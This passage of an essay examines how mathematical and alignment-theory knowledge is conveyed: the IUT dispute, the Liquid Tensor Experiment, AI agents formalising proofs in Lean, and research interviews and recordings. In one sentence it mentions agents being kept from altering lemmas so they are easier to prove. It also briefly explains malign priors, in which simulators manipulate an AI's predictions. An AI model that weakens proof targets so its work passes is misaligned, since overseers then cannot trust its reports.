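Each sum a + b = c has an associated elliptic curve, a type of cubic curve, and the curve has a number x that grows with the powers of the primes dividing a, b and c. The proof must show that x cannot be too large. Roughly, as Project LANA explains the strategy, Mochizuki wants to show that multiplying x by some whole number N, at least 2, hardly changes it:

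Nx ≤ x + C

Here C is comparatively small. It follows that x ≤ C/(N − 1), so if N is 4 and C is 30, x is at most 10.

The difficulty is finding any reason why Nx should be close to x, where x measures the size of a quantity q and Nx measures the size of q to the power N. Mochizuki takes two copies, which he calls Hodge theaters, of the arithmetic surrounding the curve. He joins them by a "Theta-link" that matches q to the power N in one copy with q in the other. No such matching can preserve both addition and multiplication, so the link keeps only a weaker structure.

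Project LANA illustrates this with a toy link between the whole numbers and polynomials with coefficients modulo 3. Both have infinitely many primes and unique factorisation, so one can match primes with primes and products with products. Suppose 2, 3 and 5 correspond to T, T + 1 and T² + 1. Addition doesn't carry over, because 2 + 3 = 5 but T + (T + 1) is not T² + 1. The link does preserve greatest common divisors. For example, 12 and 18 have the greatest common divisor 6, and the corresponding polynomials, T²(T + 1) and T(T + 1)², have the greatest common divisor T(T + 1), which corresponds to 6. IUT is far more complicated, but it too depends on finding out which calculations carry over through a link that loses information.

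Mochizuki claims one can rebuild enough of the lost structure to calculate sizes across the link if one accepts some blurring, which he calls "indeterminacies". Theorem 3.11 of the third paper gives a range of possible sizes. Corollary 3.12 states that the size of q, calculated in the ordinary way, lies within this range. Mochizuki calls the two calculations "tautologically equivalent".

### The objection and the reply

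In March 2018 Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Goethe University Frankfurt spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and Hoshi. Scholze and Stix concluded that the step to Corollary 3.12 had a flaw too serious for "small modifications" to repair.

They simplified the argument until only the sizes were left, which are ordinary real numbers, and compared two routes from one copy to the other. One route leaves sizes unchanged. The other multiplies them by the average of the squares 1², 2², 3² and so on up to a limit that depends on the curve. If the limit is 5², the factor is:

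(1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25) / 5 = 11

The two routes therefore disagree by a factor of 11. Allowing an error of that size reconciles them, but it turns 11x ≤ x + C into something like 11x ≤ 11x + C, which is true for every x and so gives no bound on x.

Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had equated objects that his theory has to keep distinct. In a 65-page manuscript from 2021, he called his critics the "redundant copies school", without naming them, and described their objections as "meaningless, superficial misunderstandings". Peter Woit, who quotes the manuscript in his blog post *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, thought its tone would discourage people from reading the technical part.

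James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length, offers an analogy in the comments on another of Woit's posts, *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*. A line of code contains an error, but no error message appears because someone has put the left half on one computer and the right half on another. Scholze and Stix ran the whole line on one computer. The analogy is helpful but assumes that Scholze and Stix are right, since Mochizuki would deny that the two halves belonged on one computer.

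Refereeing did not settle the matter either. *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, a Kyoto journal, accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor but recused himself from the review. Critics thought the published version still had the same problem.

The mathematician Kirti Joshi disagrees with both sides. In *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller Spaces III*, Joshi (2024) writes that the proof of the corollary "appears incomplete" because it depends on the existence of several logically distinct versions of the same arithmetic, which Mochizuki has not established. Joshi thinks that Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly concluded that such versions cannot exist. He claims to have constructed them and completed the proof. According to Woit, Mochizuki and Scholze both strongly disagree with Joshi, and the experts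 Woit had asked were all pessimistic about Joshi's proof.

### A wall in Lean

Project LANA began preparing in 2023 to test the disputed step in Lean. Two of its five core members, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, had led the formalisation of a difficult theorem of Scholze's. Another, Hoshi, had been on Mochizuki's side in the 2018 discussions. During their first week of intensive discussions, in February 2025, the members could not see in what sense a quantity that had crossed the link was comparable with the original. They came to call this obstacle the "wall".

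Project LANA's members needed four more such meetings to say exactly what they did not understand. There are two ways to construct a map from one number line to another. One uses q directly, and the other uses Mochizuki's reconstruction, which involves a choice. The proof needs a choice for which the two maps are the same. Mochizuki describes the relevant objects as "linked", but Project LANA points out that any two objects of this kind are linked in the obvious sense, so the word needs a more precise definition. The group believes that proving the two maps are the same would establish Corollary 3.12, and with it the abc conjecture.

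This is close to where Scholze and Stix located the problem, but LANA does not accept their argument as a refutation. It confirms that their two routes disagree. But on its reading, Mochizuki's final comparison takes place inside one of the two copies rather than between them, so the disagreement is not in itself a defect.

Mochizuki also became interested in Lean after attending a conference online in July 2025, and his group started a separate formalisation project. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents Lean as a "communication tool" and includes skeletal code for the step to Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki's group used Topaz's Lean outline of the argument up to the wall to write code meant to get past it. This gave the two sides an unusually specific text to discuss, but the code treats many parts of the argument as black boxes.

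LANA does not think the exchange has resolved the point where it was stuck. On 17 July 2026 it said it was still suspending judgement, according to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), because it does not know whether the proof has a gap or its own understanding is too shallow. Formalisation has so far made the question much more precise but has not answered it.

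### Missing knowledge, a gap, or a lack of trust

The proof may be correct but depend on tacit knowledge that Mochizuki and his circle have not managed to put into words. This would explain why most of the people who accept it have worked closely with him. But LANA has had Hoshi as a member since about the end of 2024 and can ask Mochizuki questions. In Collins's study, that kind of contact was usually what made the laser work. If something is still missing, it must be unusually hard to state. Even a long proof is not fully written up if one of its steps convinces only people who have absorbed a particular way of thinking.

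The best evidence for this explanation would be a complete Lean proof along Mochizuki's lines. Weaker evidence would be a former sceptic learning the missing step and explaining it to another outsider without Mochizuki's help. Timothy Chow, commenting on *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, argues that anyone who understood a correct proof and knew Lean well could formalise it, which would end the main controversy at once. A failed attempt to formalise the proof would show much less, because Mochizuki could blame the formalisers or the software.

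The labour required is becoming a weaker excuse for not formalising IUT. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a job that was planned to take people five years. A good deal of background mathematics would have to be added to Lean before IUT could be formalised, but if its proof is complete, labour should not delay the work for long. A Lean proof of the abc conjecture by a different route would settle the conjecture but leave the dispute about Mochizuki's argument open.

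The second explanation is that the proof has a gap. To establish this, someone would have to prove that no choice makes LANA's two maps coincide. Mochizuki would also have to agree beforehand that his proof needs them to coincide, since he rejected the simplified version that Scholze and Stix refuted. Even then, the abc conjecture might be true, and Joshi or someone else might repair the argument. On present evidence, a gap seems more likely than knowledge that nobody can convey, because a willing group that included one of Mochizuki's closest colleagues could not write the step down. However, LANA's members know the material far better than most critics, and they have not drawn that conclusion.

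Distrust has made the dispute slower to resolve. According to Woit, Mochizuki arranged his website so that readers had to go through his own page on the 2018 discussions to reach the report by Scholze and Stix. On the other side, an anonymous commenter on Woit's blog called the affair "at best common crankery, and at worst, fraud". The same commenter had pointed out eight to ten serious errors to other mathematicians over a decade and found that they usually accepted the problem within days. Wentworth and Lorell reacted in much the same way to the counterexample to their theorem. In 2023 Nobuo Kawakami, a Japanese technology entrepreneur, offered $1 million for the first paper to demonstrate an essential flaw in IUT, but the offer does not resolve the two sides' disagreement about what counts as one.

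Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that few experts now want to discuss the subject, and that both Mochizuki and Stix refuse to talk to journalists. Benjamin Collas, a mathematician in Kyoto, is organising an international research year for 2027 and 2028, where specialists can work together on related geometry outside the dispute. If distrust were the main obstacle, a neutral group on speaking terms with Mochizuki should have been able to get past it. LANA is close to being such a group, though not wholly independent because Kawakami also helps to fund it, and it got stuck at its first meeting. Distrust therefore explains the dispute's length better than it explains why nobody outside Mochizuki's circle can supply the missing step.

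## Peter Scholze's doubtful proof, checked line by line in Lean

Peter Scholze, one of the two mathematicians who rejected Mochizuki's proof in 2018, had doubts about one of his own proofs two years later. On 5 December 2020, in *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, he challenged others to formalise a theorem by him and Dustin Clausen so that a computer could check it. He thought the theorem might be his most important to date.

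### A theorem its author did not quite trust

The theorem belongs to condensed mathematics, which Clausen and Scholze had been developing for two years as a replacement for topological spaces. A topological space is a set of points with a notion of which points are close together, and it does not combine well with algebra. For example, one can make a second copy of the real numbers in which no two numbers are close. The map that sends each number in this copy to itself in the original respects addition, and the usual algebraic measures of how far a map is from a perfect match are both zero, even though the two copies are different. In condensed mathematics, one of these measures is not zero.

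A condensed set describes a space through the maps into it from simpler, dust-like sets. In Scholze's example, the strings of digits that can follow a decimal point form such a set, and treating pairs like 0.0999… and 0.1000… as the same number turns it into the numbers from 0 to 1.

The real numbers were the difficult case. The theorem says that for certain "liquid" spaces,

Extⁱ(M, V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1

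Here M is a space of measures on a dust-like set, and V is a space with a suitable notion of length. If Ext¹ is zero, the only way to build a larger space out of V and M is to put them side by side. The higher Ext groups measure subtler complications. With this theorem, mathematicians could treat much of functional analysis, the study of infinite-dimensional spaces such as spaces of functions, as algebra. They could apply the theorem without working through the hard estimates in its proof.

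One of Scholze's worries was that others would use the theorem as a black box, so a mistake in its proof might go unnoticed. He had spent much of 2019 on the proof, "almost getting crazy over it", and believed nobody else had dared to look at the details. Study groups around the world were reading about condensed mathematics, but as far as he knew, all of them had stopped before this proof, which he admitted was not much fun. He was 99.9% sure the proof was correct but did not think that was enough.

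Scholze also knew that he could be persuasive when he was wrong. In the selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad he twice got full marks for an incorrect solution, and some top mathematicians once accepted his proof of a well-known conjecture before a fatal mistake turned up. Mochizuki had the opposite problem, since few people believed him, but neither reaction is strong evidence of whether a proof is correct.

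This proof was also easy to get wrong, because its many constants have to be chosen in the right order. Its central statement has the form "for every … there exists …" three times. The order matters even in the simplest case, since for every number there is a larger one, but no number is larger than all the others.

Johan Commelin, later a member of Project LANA, had asked Scholze for a public statement. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that Commelin was afraid he would spend two years on the check and then hear that everybody already knew the theorem was true because Scholze had proved it.

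### Unstated steps and blueprints

Even the small theorem about sums of two squares contains steps that a human reader supplies without noticing. The identity that proves it, (a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)², is false if it is stated in Lean for natural numbers, because Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. With a = c = 1 and b = d = 2, the left side is 25, but on the right 1 − 4 becomes 0 and the total is 0² + 4² = 16. The formaliser has to specify that the numbers are integers, so that 1 − 4 is −3 and the right side is 9 + 16 = 25.

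A large formalisation usually starts from a blueprint, a human-readable plan that splits the proof into definitions and lemmas and shows which depend on which. Here is one for the claim that a product of any number of sums of two squares is itself a sum of two squares:

| Entry | Content | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | n is a sum of two squares if n = x² + y² for some integers x and y | |
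| Lemma A | If m and n are sums of two squares, so is mn | Definition |
| Lemma B | 1 is a sum of two squares | Definition |
| Theorem | Every finite product of sums of two squares is a sum of two squares | Lemmas A and B |

Three strangers could work on the two lemmas and the theorem at the same time. Lean accepts a placeholder for a missing proof, so the person proving the theorem can use the lemmas before anyone has proved them, without knowing how the proofs go. Lemma B is needed because a finite product in Lean may have no factors, in which case its value is 1. The lemma holds only because 1 = 1² + 0², so the formaliser has to decide whether zero is allowed. If a theorist had changed her mind about zero without telling anyone, she would have to state the change at this point.

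Commelin and Patrick Massot made the blueprint for Scholze's theorem by editing and expanding his lecture notes. In the published version, *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Scholze, 2023), the second remark is that the natural numbers include 0.

### Nineteen months of work

On 20 January 2021, Commelin (2021) told other Lean users in *liquid tensor experiment* that he, Adam Topaz and Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had formalised the statement they wanted to prove first. He saw proving it as one of two independent strands of work. Volunteers finished that proof in June 2021, according to the Lean community's progress report, *Liquid Tensor Experiment*. They completed the whole theorem on 14 July 2022, during a workshop in Providence, Rhode Island. The Lean community's announcement, *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022), lists 18 people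 who worked on the formalisation, including Commelin as leader, and six who gave technical help.

The part Scholze had doubted took six months to check, and the rest, which was mostly standard theory, took thirteen. Much of that theory was not yet in Lean, and Topaz in particular had to add a great deal of it.

Scholze wrote about the results in June 2021. His proof was correct apart from small imprecisions, one of which had made him nervous. The proof measures a class of elements by the smallest size among its members, but there may be no smallest, just as the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on approach 0 without reaching it. The argument therefore has to use a member whose size is only nearly the smallest, which slightly changes the estimates that follow. Minor corrections were enough, but Scholze thought that someone checking by hand would probably have missed the problem. One lemma also needed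 a corrected hypothesis.

While formalising the proof, Commelin found a simpler substitute for the Breen–Deligne resolution, which Scholze had used to replace a group by a sequence of simpler ones. Nobody had written the resolution out explicitly, and the proof that it exists uses stable homotopy theory, an advanced subject. To postpone formalising all this, the team listed only the properties of the resolution that Scholze's proof needed. Commelin then noticed that a more elementary and completely explicit object has those properties, so the proof no longer needed stable homotopy theory.

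The work also helped Scholze understand why his proof worked, which he had not known when he found it. The theorem is about real numbers, but the proof goes through power series with whole-number coefficients, and in the challenge he wondered whether he had chosen this route only because he was a number theorist. The volunteers had to formalise some convex geometry for one lemma, and this made Scholze realise that the route turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about integers.

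Scholze answered the volunteers' mathematical questions throughout, so the project does not show that strangers could have formalised the proof from his notes alone. But by the end, nobody had to take his word for any step or hold the whole argument in their head, which Scholze himself had found almost impossible. Commelin's talk on the project is aptly titled *Breaking the one-mind-barrier* (Commelin, 2022).

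### Formalisation by machines

In August 2025, *Embracing AI and Formalization* (Alper 2025) still described many AI tools as less effective for Lean than one would hope. A year later, Anthropic's AI model Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working from a 1995 account of the proof by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that this took about six billion tokens (fragments of words) of output, but does not give the cost in money. According to the accompanying timeline, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasional comments about priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". Copies of Claude worked in parallel as agents and adapted 106 files from earlier projects by human formalisers.

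The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to another platform. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) describes this platform as splitting large theorems into small tasks for people and AI agents, with a graph of the dependencies. Such a graph is essentially a blueprint for machines. The agents usually checked whether a statement was true before working on it, and they caught several false ones early.

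Buzzard has £1 million over five years to formalise a more modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He compiled Anthropic's code and confirmed the result in *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. He also wondered there whether Anthropic had spent more than he was given. He is continuing his project, partly because he promised a document that lets people explore the modern proof.

Formalising an ordinary research paper now takes much less work. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, reports that formalising a 145-page paper he wrote with Vicol took about 36 hours and produced 270,000 lines. He uses several subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT, recommends the $200 versions, and runs the agents on a server with many processors. He chooses the theorem and the source texts and writes the opening instructions. One agent then makes a dependency graph and "freezes" the most important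 statements in Lean, so that other agents cannot alter a lemma to make it easier to prove.

The company AxiomMath claims to have translated a much larger text, the 7,654-page Stacks Project, a reference work in algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean (UA.News, *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*). That is roughly 2,000 lines per page, about the same as for Armstrong's paper. Machine-written code is longer than it needs to be, so this ratio exaggerates how much the human authors left unstated.

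Several leading formalisers, including Buzzard, Commelin and Topaz, doubt that AI-written Lean code is useful in itself. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that used AI to formalise results on sphere packing while volunteers were already working on them. The volunteers found it easier to throw the code away than to clean it up. People who formalise by hand also notice how to improve the concepts, as Commelin did with the Breen–Deligne resolution.

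Their criticism applies best to theorems that nobody seriously doubts. A researcher with a one-person agenda is more often in Scholze's position in 2020, with a proof that perhaps nobody else has read closely. Outsiders would learn something from even an ugly formal proof.

### Alignment theory in Lean

At least one result from alignment theory exists in Lean, the theorem about natural latents that David Lorell announced in August 2026. Its statement needs only finite variables and standard measures of information, which all have exact definitions.

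Kosoy's regret bounds for imprecise bandits look like another good candidate, since her thesis defines everything exactly. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) gives instructions for self-contained papers of up to 150 pages, and the thesis is only a little longer. If Armstrong's experience is typical, the job might take days. Somebody would have to supply the technical proof that the thesis leaves out.

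Other parts of these agendas are not ready to be formalised. Nobody can state ARC's matching sampling principle in Lean until somebody defines "mechanistic", and formalising Eisenstat's "almost perfect condensation" would first require choosing between his definitions. Better AI may not help much with this. Cabannes (2026), in *AutoformBench*, tested AI models on 341 theorems from 24 advanced texts and found that success depended less on the field than on whether a model could build the missing definitions and lemmas. Those models at least had an informal proof and a target statement that mathematicians had already written in Lean. Armstrong recommends giving the agents several different accounts of a theorem, but a new agenda often has only one.

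A definition can also be exact but wrong, as in the first extension of Lorell's theorem to more variables, and Liehr and colleagues warn that a Lean certificate does not rule this out. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime above 2 is a sum of two squares, because there are no such primes. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a less obvious mismatch, found by a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge, between the Lean code for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution. Many people in an established field can notice such a mismatch, but in a one-person agenda perhaps only the architect can.

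Lean code does not explain why someone chose a definition or gave up on an approach. Someone who reads only the code for Scholze's theorem will find the power series but not his later explanation of why they help. On the third day of the Fermat project, one agent gave up its planned proof of a statement about modular functions after another pointed out that certain denominators could grow without limit. It noted that the statement might still be true. A successor would want to know this, but the finished proof does not need it, and the note comes from the agent's written reasoning, of which Anthropic published only excerpts.

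## Recorded lectures, interviews and live research sessions

A recording can preserve some of the reasoning that Lean code leaves out. In a lecture, a researcher presents her theory in the order she thinks people should learn it. An interviewer's questions can bring out motives and opinions that she never thought to write down. In a live research session, viewers can watch her choose what to try and see some attempts fail. Kosoy has published lectures and given several interviews, but she has apparently not published a live session.

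### Lectures and a reading list

In October 2024 Kosoy published a YouTube playlist of lectures on the LTA that she had given to that winter's MATS students. She hoped it would help anyone who wanted to learn the agenda. The lectures leave out infra-Bayesian physicalism, one of the theory's main extensions, and metacognitive agents, for which she pointed to an older talk. She apologised for the bad sound. Recording the lectures still made her teaching public with little extra work, since she was giving them anyway.

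Kosoy meant the playlist to complement her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, which she published in 2023. Until then, she had sent the list only to people who asked for it, "out of some sense of perfectionism". She had not read every book on it cover to cover, and thought there might be better sources for some topics. As requests became more frequent, she decided a flawed list was better than none.

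The list is useful mainly because it tells students what they can skip. For example, it recommends only the first four chapters of a textbook on functional analysis, and one chapter each from standard works on information theory and AI. The books are easy to find, but choosing the chapters requires knowing the agenda. When readers nominated the list for LessWrong's annual review of the best posts, Kosoy was not sure why they thought it deserved a place. Collins would probably class her knowledge of which chapters matter as relational knowledge, which she had kept back partly because she underestimated how much others needed it.

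### What an interviewer can draw out

Daniel Filan interviewed Kosoy about infra-Bayesianism on his podcast AXRP in March 2021, half a year after the first posts appeared. When she mentioned in passing that the theory was connected to logic, Filan asked her to say more, because he had not noticed the connection when he read the posts. Kosoy replied that the posts had hardly discussed it.

She then outlined the idea, with "and" as the overlap of two sets of distributions and "or" as the smallest suitable set that contains both. The sets have to be convex, which means that if two distributions belong to a set, so does every weighted average of them. This gives an unusual logic, as one can see from a coin. Let A be "the chance of heads is exactly 0.5", B "it is 0" and C "it is 1". The smallest convex set containing B and C is the whole range from 0 to 1, so:

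A and (B or C) = "the chance is 0.5"

(A and B) or (A and C) = a contradiction

In ordinary logic, the two lines would always be equivalent. Kosoy hoped that calculations might be easier in the new logic, but said that she and Appel had not proved anything about that. Two years later, MATS students tried to develop the idea and ran into the continuity problems described earlier. Anyone who heard the interview in 2021 already had a rough description of the students' project and a fair account of how little had been proved.

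The second interview, *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), covers infra-Bayesian physicalism, which the lectures omit. Most theories of AI describe the world through the agent's own observations. Kosoy illustrated the problem with this by imagining someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera. The AI might then consider the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black. A physicist would find this absurd, but the AI can describe "all my pixels are black" very briefly, so it gives the hypothesis far too much weight. A physicalist agent instead describes the whole universe from outside and looks for places where its own program is running.

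When Filan asked which follow-up work excited her most, Kosoy announced a result about quantum mechanics. Physicists cannot measure certain pairs of quantities at the same time, such as an electron's spin along a vertical and a horizontal axis. In her hypothesis every quantity nevertheless has a definite value. For an electron with an even chance of each result, the probabilities would be:

| | Left | Right |
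|---|---|---|
| Up | t | 0.5 − t |
| Down | 0.5 − t | t |

Every row and column adds up to 0.5, as quantum mechanics requires, but the hypothesis allows any t from 0 to 0.5. The agent assumes the worst case, which in this theory means the universe runs as few computations as possible. Kosoy believed she could prove that this reproduces the usual predictions of quantum mechanics, but she had only sketched the proof and was fully confident only of some simple special cases.

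Filan recalled a theorem that limits theories of this type, and asked whether Kosoy's gave up locality, the principle that distant events cannot influence each other instantly. She agreed that it was "absolutely not local", but thought it was still compatible with special relativity. A physicist would want to know this before spending time on the theory, and she had not mentioned it until he asked. Yegreg's article on the subject, mentioned earlier, appeared about two years later.

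Filan also asked Kosoy about her day-to-day research. She starts with the strongest simplifying assumptions that still leave something non-trivial to prove, and removes them one at a time once she has a theorem. The bandits in her thesis fit this description, and in 2021 she had already told Filan that the first paper would probably prove regret bounds in some basic setting of that sort. But a student cannot learn from this rule alone when a simplification has gone too far. Kosoy's test is whether the result takes real work to prove or follows directly from the definitions, and judging that takes experience.

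Filan's final question was whether there was anything he should have asked, and Kosoy chose malign priors, a problem raised by Paul Christiano. An AI that prefers simple hypotheses may conclude that it is living in a simulation, because whoever runs the simulation can make it easy to describe. If this saves 100 bits of description, the AI will favour the hypothesis by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, and the simulators can then manipulate its predictions. Kosoy made an admission of a sort that authors seldom put in a paper's abstract: she was still "a little confused" about whether some ordinary agents might discover physicalism for themselves and avoid part of the problem.

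An interviewee may also withhold ideas deliberately. In a 2023 video interview, Will Petillo suggested that future systems might combine language models with reinforcement learning. Kosoy agreed in general, but declined to speculate about what would make AI more powerful, because "it's not good information to have out there".

### Who could follow the podcast

Readers who had trouble with the written sequence were often grateful for the 2021 interview. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, said that thanks to the interview he had "finally understood this sequence enough to write a summary". In the summary, he credited infra-Bayesianism with making decisions without definite probabilities, and Kosoy replied that economists and decision theorists already did this. Her contribution was to combine it with the theory of reinforcement learning.

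Shah also asked why an agent should plan for the worst case, since planning for the best case seemed to give the same results if one adjusted the rest of the theory. Kosoy answered that only worst-case planning provides guarantees, and announced an unpublished theorem. The theorem concerns a series of increasingly strict demands, each specifying how much the agent must earn in every environment. Under mild assumptions, the solution to a single infra-Bayesian problem meets the strictest demand that any agent can meet. This is a good reason to take the worst case seriously, but the theorem was available only in the comments.

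Filan had intended the interview as context for the posts, not a replacement. Some listeners organised a Zoom discussion for people who had heard it, and collected their questions in *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*. One participant had found the "8 posts of math" scary and had not read them. Another could not see why an ordinary Bayesian would struggle with a sequence in which every even bit is zero and the odd bits are unpredictable. They thought a Bayesian who prefers short programs should learn the even bits easily.

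The answer emerged only after several exchanges. Any program that fits the data has to contain a list of the odd bits seen so far. A program that keeps printing zeros in the even places after the list runs out is hardly shorter than one that switches to ones at that point. The Bayesian therefore has little reason to be confident about the next even bit, however many zeros it has seen. Filan told the listener that he had not understood infra-Bayesian learning theory during the interview and "was too afraid to ask". He raised the same example when he interviewed Kosoy again the following year, and she confirmed that ignorance about the odd bits can stop a Bayesian from learning the even ones.

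Some people had trouble following the interview. A humanities graduate followed roughly the first 20 minutes, then stopped at 28:19 to look up convex sets and found only explanations that assumed linear algebra. Filan said that listeners could ignore the term and that he should perhaps have told them so in the episode. Another reader of the transcript quoted the sentence where they got lost, which contains a mistake. Kosoy had just introduced the hypothesis that all the even bits are zero, but then described distributions in which the odd bits are zero and the even bits can be anything. Neither she nor Filan corrected this. The reader may have been lost for other reasons, but Kosoy would probably have caught the mistake if she had been revising a text.

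These reactions come from people who cared enough to comment, so we can't tell from them what share of listeners the interview helped. They suggest that the discussion afterwards was about as valuable as the recording. AXRP has also interviewed Scott Garrabrant about finite factored sets and Paul Christiano about existential risk, and a group that wanted to learn from those interviews could arrange a similar discussion.

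### Research with the mistakes left in

Live sessions are much rarer. The best example from AI safety is *Real-Time Research Recording* (2022), in which Neel Nanda filmed himself studying the inner workings of a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. Transformers are normally given each word's position. Nanda withheld this information, trained the network to repeat the previous word, and found that a two-layer network could derive the positions itself.

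He called the recording "warts and all", and it includes about 15 minutes spent on sudden jumps in the network's error. One viewer was fairly sure of the cause. The learning rate determines how much each training step changes the network, and Nanda apparently wanted to raise it gradually over the first 100 steps and then hold it steady:

Intended multiplier = the smaller of (step ÷ 100) and 1

Multiplier in the code = the larger of (step ÷ 100) and 1

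With the second rule, the multiplier stays at 1 for 100 steps and then keeps growing, so by step 1,000 the learning rate is ten times too high. A paper would have contained only the corrected code. A beginner watching the video learns how an experienced researcher looks for such a fault, and that the search may not succeed. Another viewer, new to the field, asked for more researchers to film themselves at work.

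Mathematicians have also worked in public on easier problems. In the University of Adelaide's *Trying maths live on Twitter* (2019), a blogger describes posting partial solutions to puzzles as they came, and replying to the mistakes instead of deleting them, to counter the impression that mathematics is slick and easy. In *Twitch Solves IMO Shortlist*, Evan Chen announces a live stream on some Fridays, where he works on problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad. These problems are hard, but they are known to have solutions that a strong student could find in a few hours, while a theorist looking for the right definition has no assurance that it exists or can be found that quickly.

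None of the alignment theorists discussed in earlier sections seems to have published a comparable session, possibly because there would be little to see. According to an essay on tacit knowledge on the blog Nintil, a video of somebody cooking can teach a viewer to recognise when a dish is done, even if the cook cannot explain it, whereas a video of somebody meditating teaches almost nothing. Nanda's viewers could watch his code and graphs. They would learn much less from watching a theorist stare at a whiteboard for ten minutes, unless she thought aloud.

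### Does thinking aloud change the thinking?

A recording of somebody thinking aloud would be misleading if talking changed how they think. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people who think aloud put into words what they are already attending to in short-term memory, so speaking should slow them down without affecting how well they do. Asking them to describe or explain their thoughts is different, because they must produce information they would not otherwise have needed.

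Fox, Ericsson and Best tested this prediction in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011) by combining 94 studies, which had almost 3,500 participants in total. Each study compared people who talked while they did a task with others who did it silently. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero and would account for less than 0.1% of the variation in scores. People who had to explain their thoughts, however, did better than the silent groups. All forms of talking tended to make the tasks take longer. Ericsson was testing his own theory, but the result rests on a large number of comparisons.

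In some cases, thinking aloud changes how well people perform. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, began with 30 younger and 31 older adults and found that thinking aloud raised the older group's scores on Raven's Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. Some psychologists also argue that talking interferes with insight problems, where the answer tends to come suddenly. This interference would matter more to mathematicians, since much of their progress depends on sudden insights.

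The meta-analysis is reassuring about sessions in which a theorist spends half an hour on a lemma, since this resembles a laboratory task in having a clear goal. It is much weaker evidence about how she chooses her next problem, which may take months and has no answer that can be marked right or wrong. Explaining probably helps in mathematics too. Writing *Logical Induction* left its authors less confused, and Filan's question about somebody who converts to infra-Bayesianism in middle age made Kosoy wonder for the first time how the theory might apply to human reasoning. But if explaining improves the work, a session in which the theorist constantly explains herself does not show how she thinks alone.

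### What experts leave out

The experiments compared performance, so they do not show whether the spoken record was complete. A person can think aloud without losing accuracy and still omit most of what matters. If Ericsson and Simon are right, people can report only what they are attending to, and Polanyi's cyclist does not attend to the small movements that keep her upright. A theorist may likewise dismiss an approach so quickly that she never notices that she considered it.

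Nintil's essay retells two cases in which experts left out something crucial. In the first, from a later study by Collins, Western physicists could not reproduce Russian measurements on samples of sapphire. One of the Russians greased the thread in his apparatus by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, which someone watching him could see. A group in Glasgow adopted the method, although only some of its members had suitable skin. The second case is Fogbank, a material for nuclear weapons that American engineers tried to make again after several decades. They had the instructions and could talk to people from the original team, but the process depended on an impurity that nobody on that team had known about. Interviews could, at least in principle, have revealed how the thread was greased, but not the role of the impurity.

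Both cases concern physical materials, and mathematics has no exact equivalent of skin grease. The closest equivalent is perhaps an assumption that holds in every example a theorist happens to use. Wentworth's misleading intuition from physics about conserved information was something like this, and an interviewer might have exposed it sooner by asking for an example outside physics.

Collins also suggested that scientists report how hard a result was to obtain. In his imaginary example, a team needed 17 months and about 165 attempts to succeed the first time, and now usually succeeds in seven. Mathematicians could easily do the same. A student who knows that a lemma took its author four months is less likely to give up after a week or conclude that she is stupid.

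### Three objections to recordings

Recordings are slow to search. Nintil's author notes that he can read faster than anyone can speak, and that a text lets him jump between sections and keep several documents open. Transcripts remove much of this disadvantage, and AXRP publishes them with headings. But software and typists make mistakes with technical words. In the transcript of the 2021 interview, Kosoy's new logic is "not distributed", where she must have meant "not distributive", so a search for the correct term would miss the passage. "Propositional logic" appears as "prepositional logic". The architect could correct such errors in about an hour, probably more reliably than anyone else.

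People may also perform for the camera. The Adelaide blogger had to decide to be "vulnerable", and a theorist with a reputation to protect might choose a problem she has already solved. In the AXRP interview, however, the interviewer, Filan, hid his confusion, so his listeners missed an explanation. An interviewer who is willing to look ignorant is therefore more useful than one who has prepared clever questions. Recording in private and deciding later what to publish would help both the theorist and the interviewer, and would also suit a theorist who worries about revealing something dangerous.

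The most serious objection to recordings is that viewers watch the work without practising it. Appel thought people would learn infra-Bayesianism better from his "Infra-exercises", which lead the reader to reinvent a good part of the theory, than by working through the old posts. But the exercises contained little motivation and were uneven in difficulty, and few people completed enough of them to give him useful feedback. Nintil's author believes that students could acquire expertise faster from a large library of worked examples with context, but presents this as an untested hypothesis. Both ideas suggest that viewers could practise with a recording by pausing before each decision, attempting the next step, and only then watching what the theorist did.

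### A one-hour session

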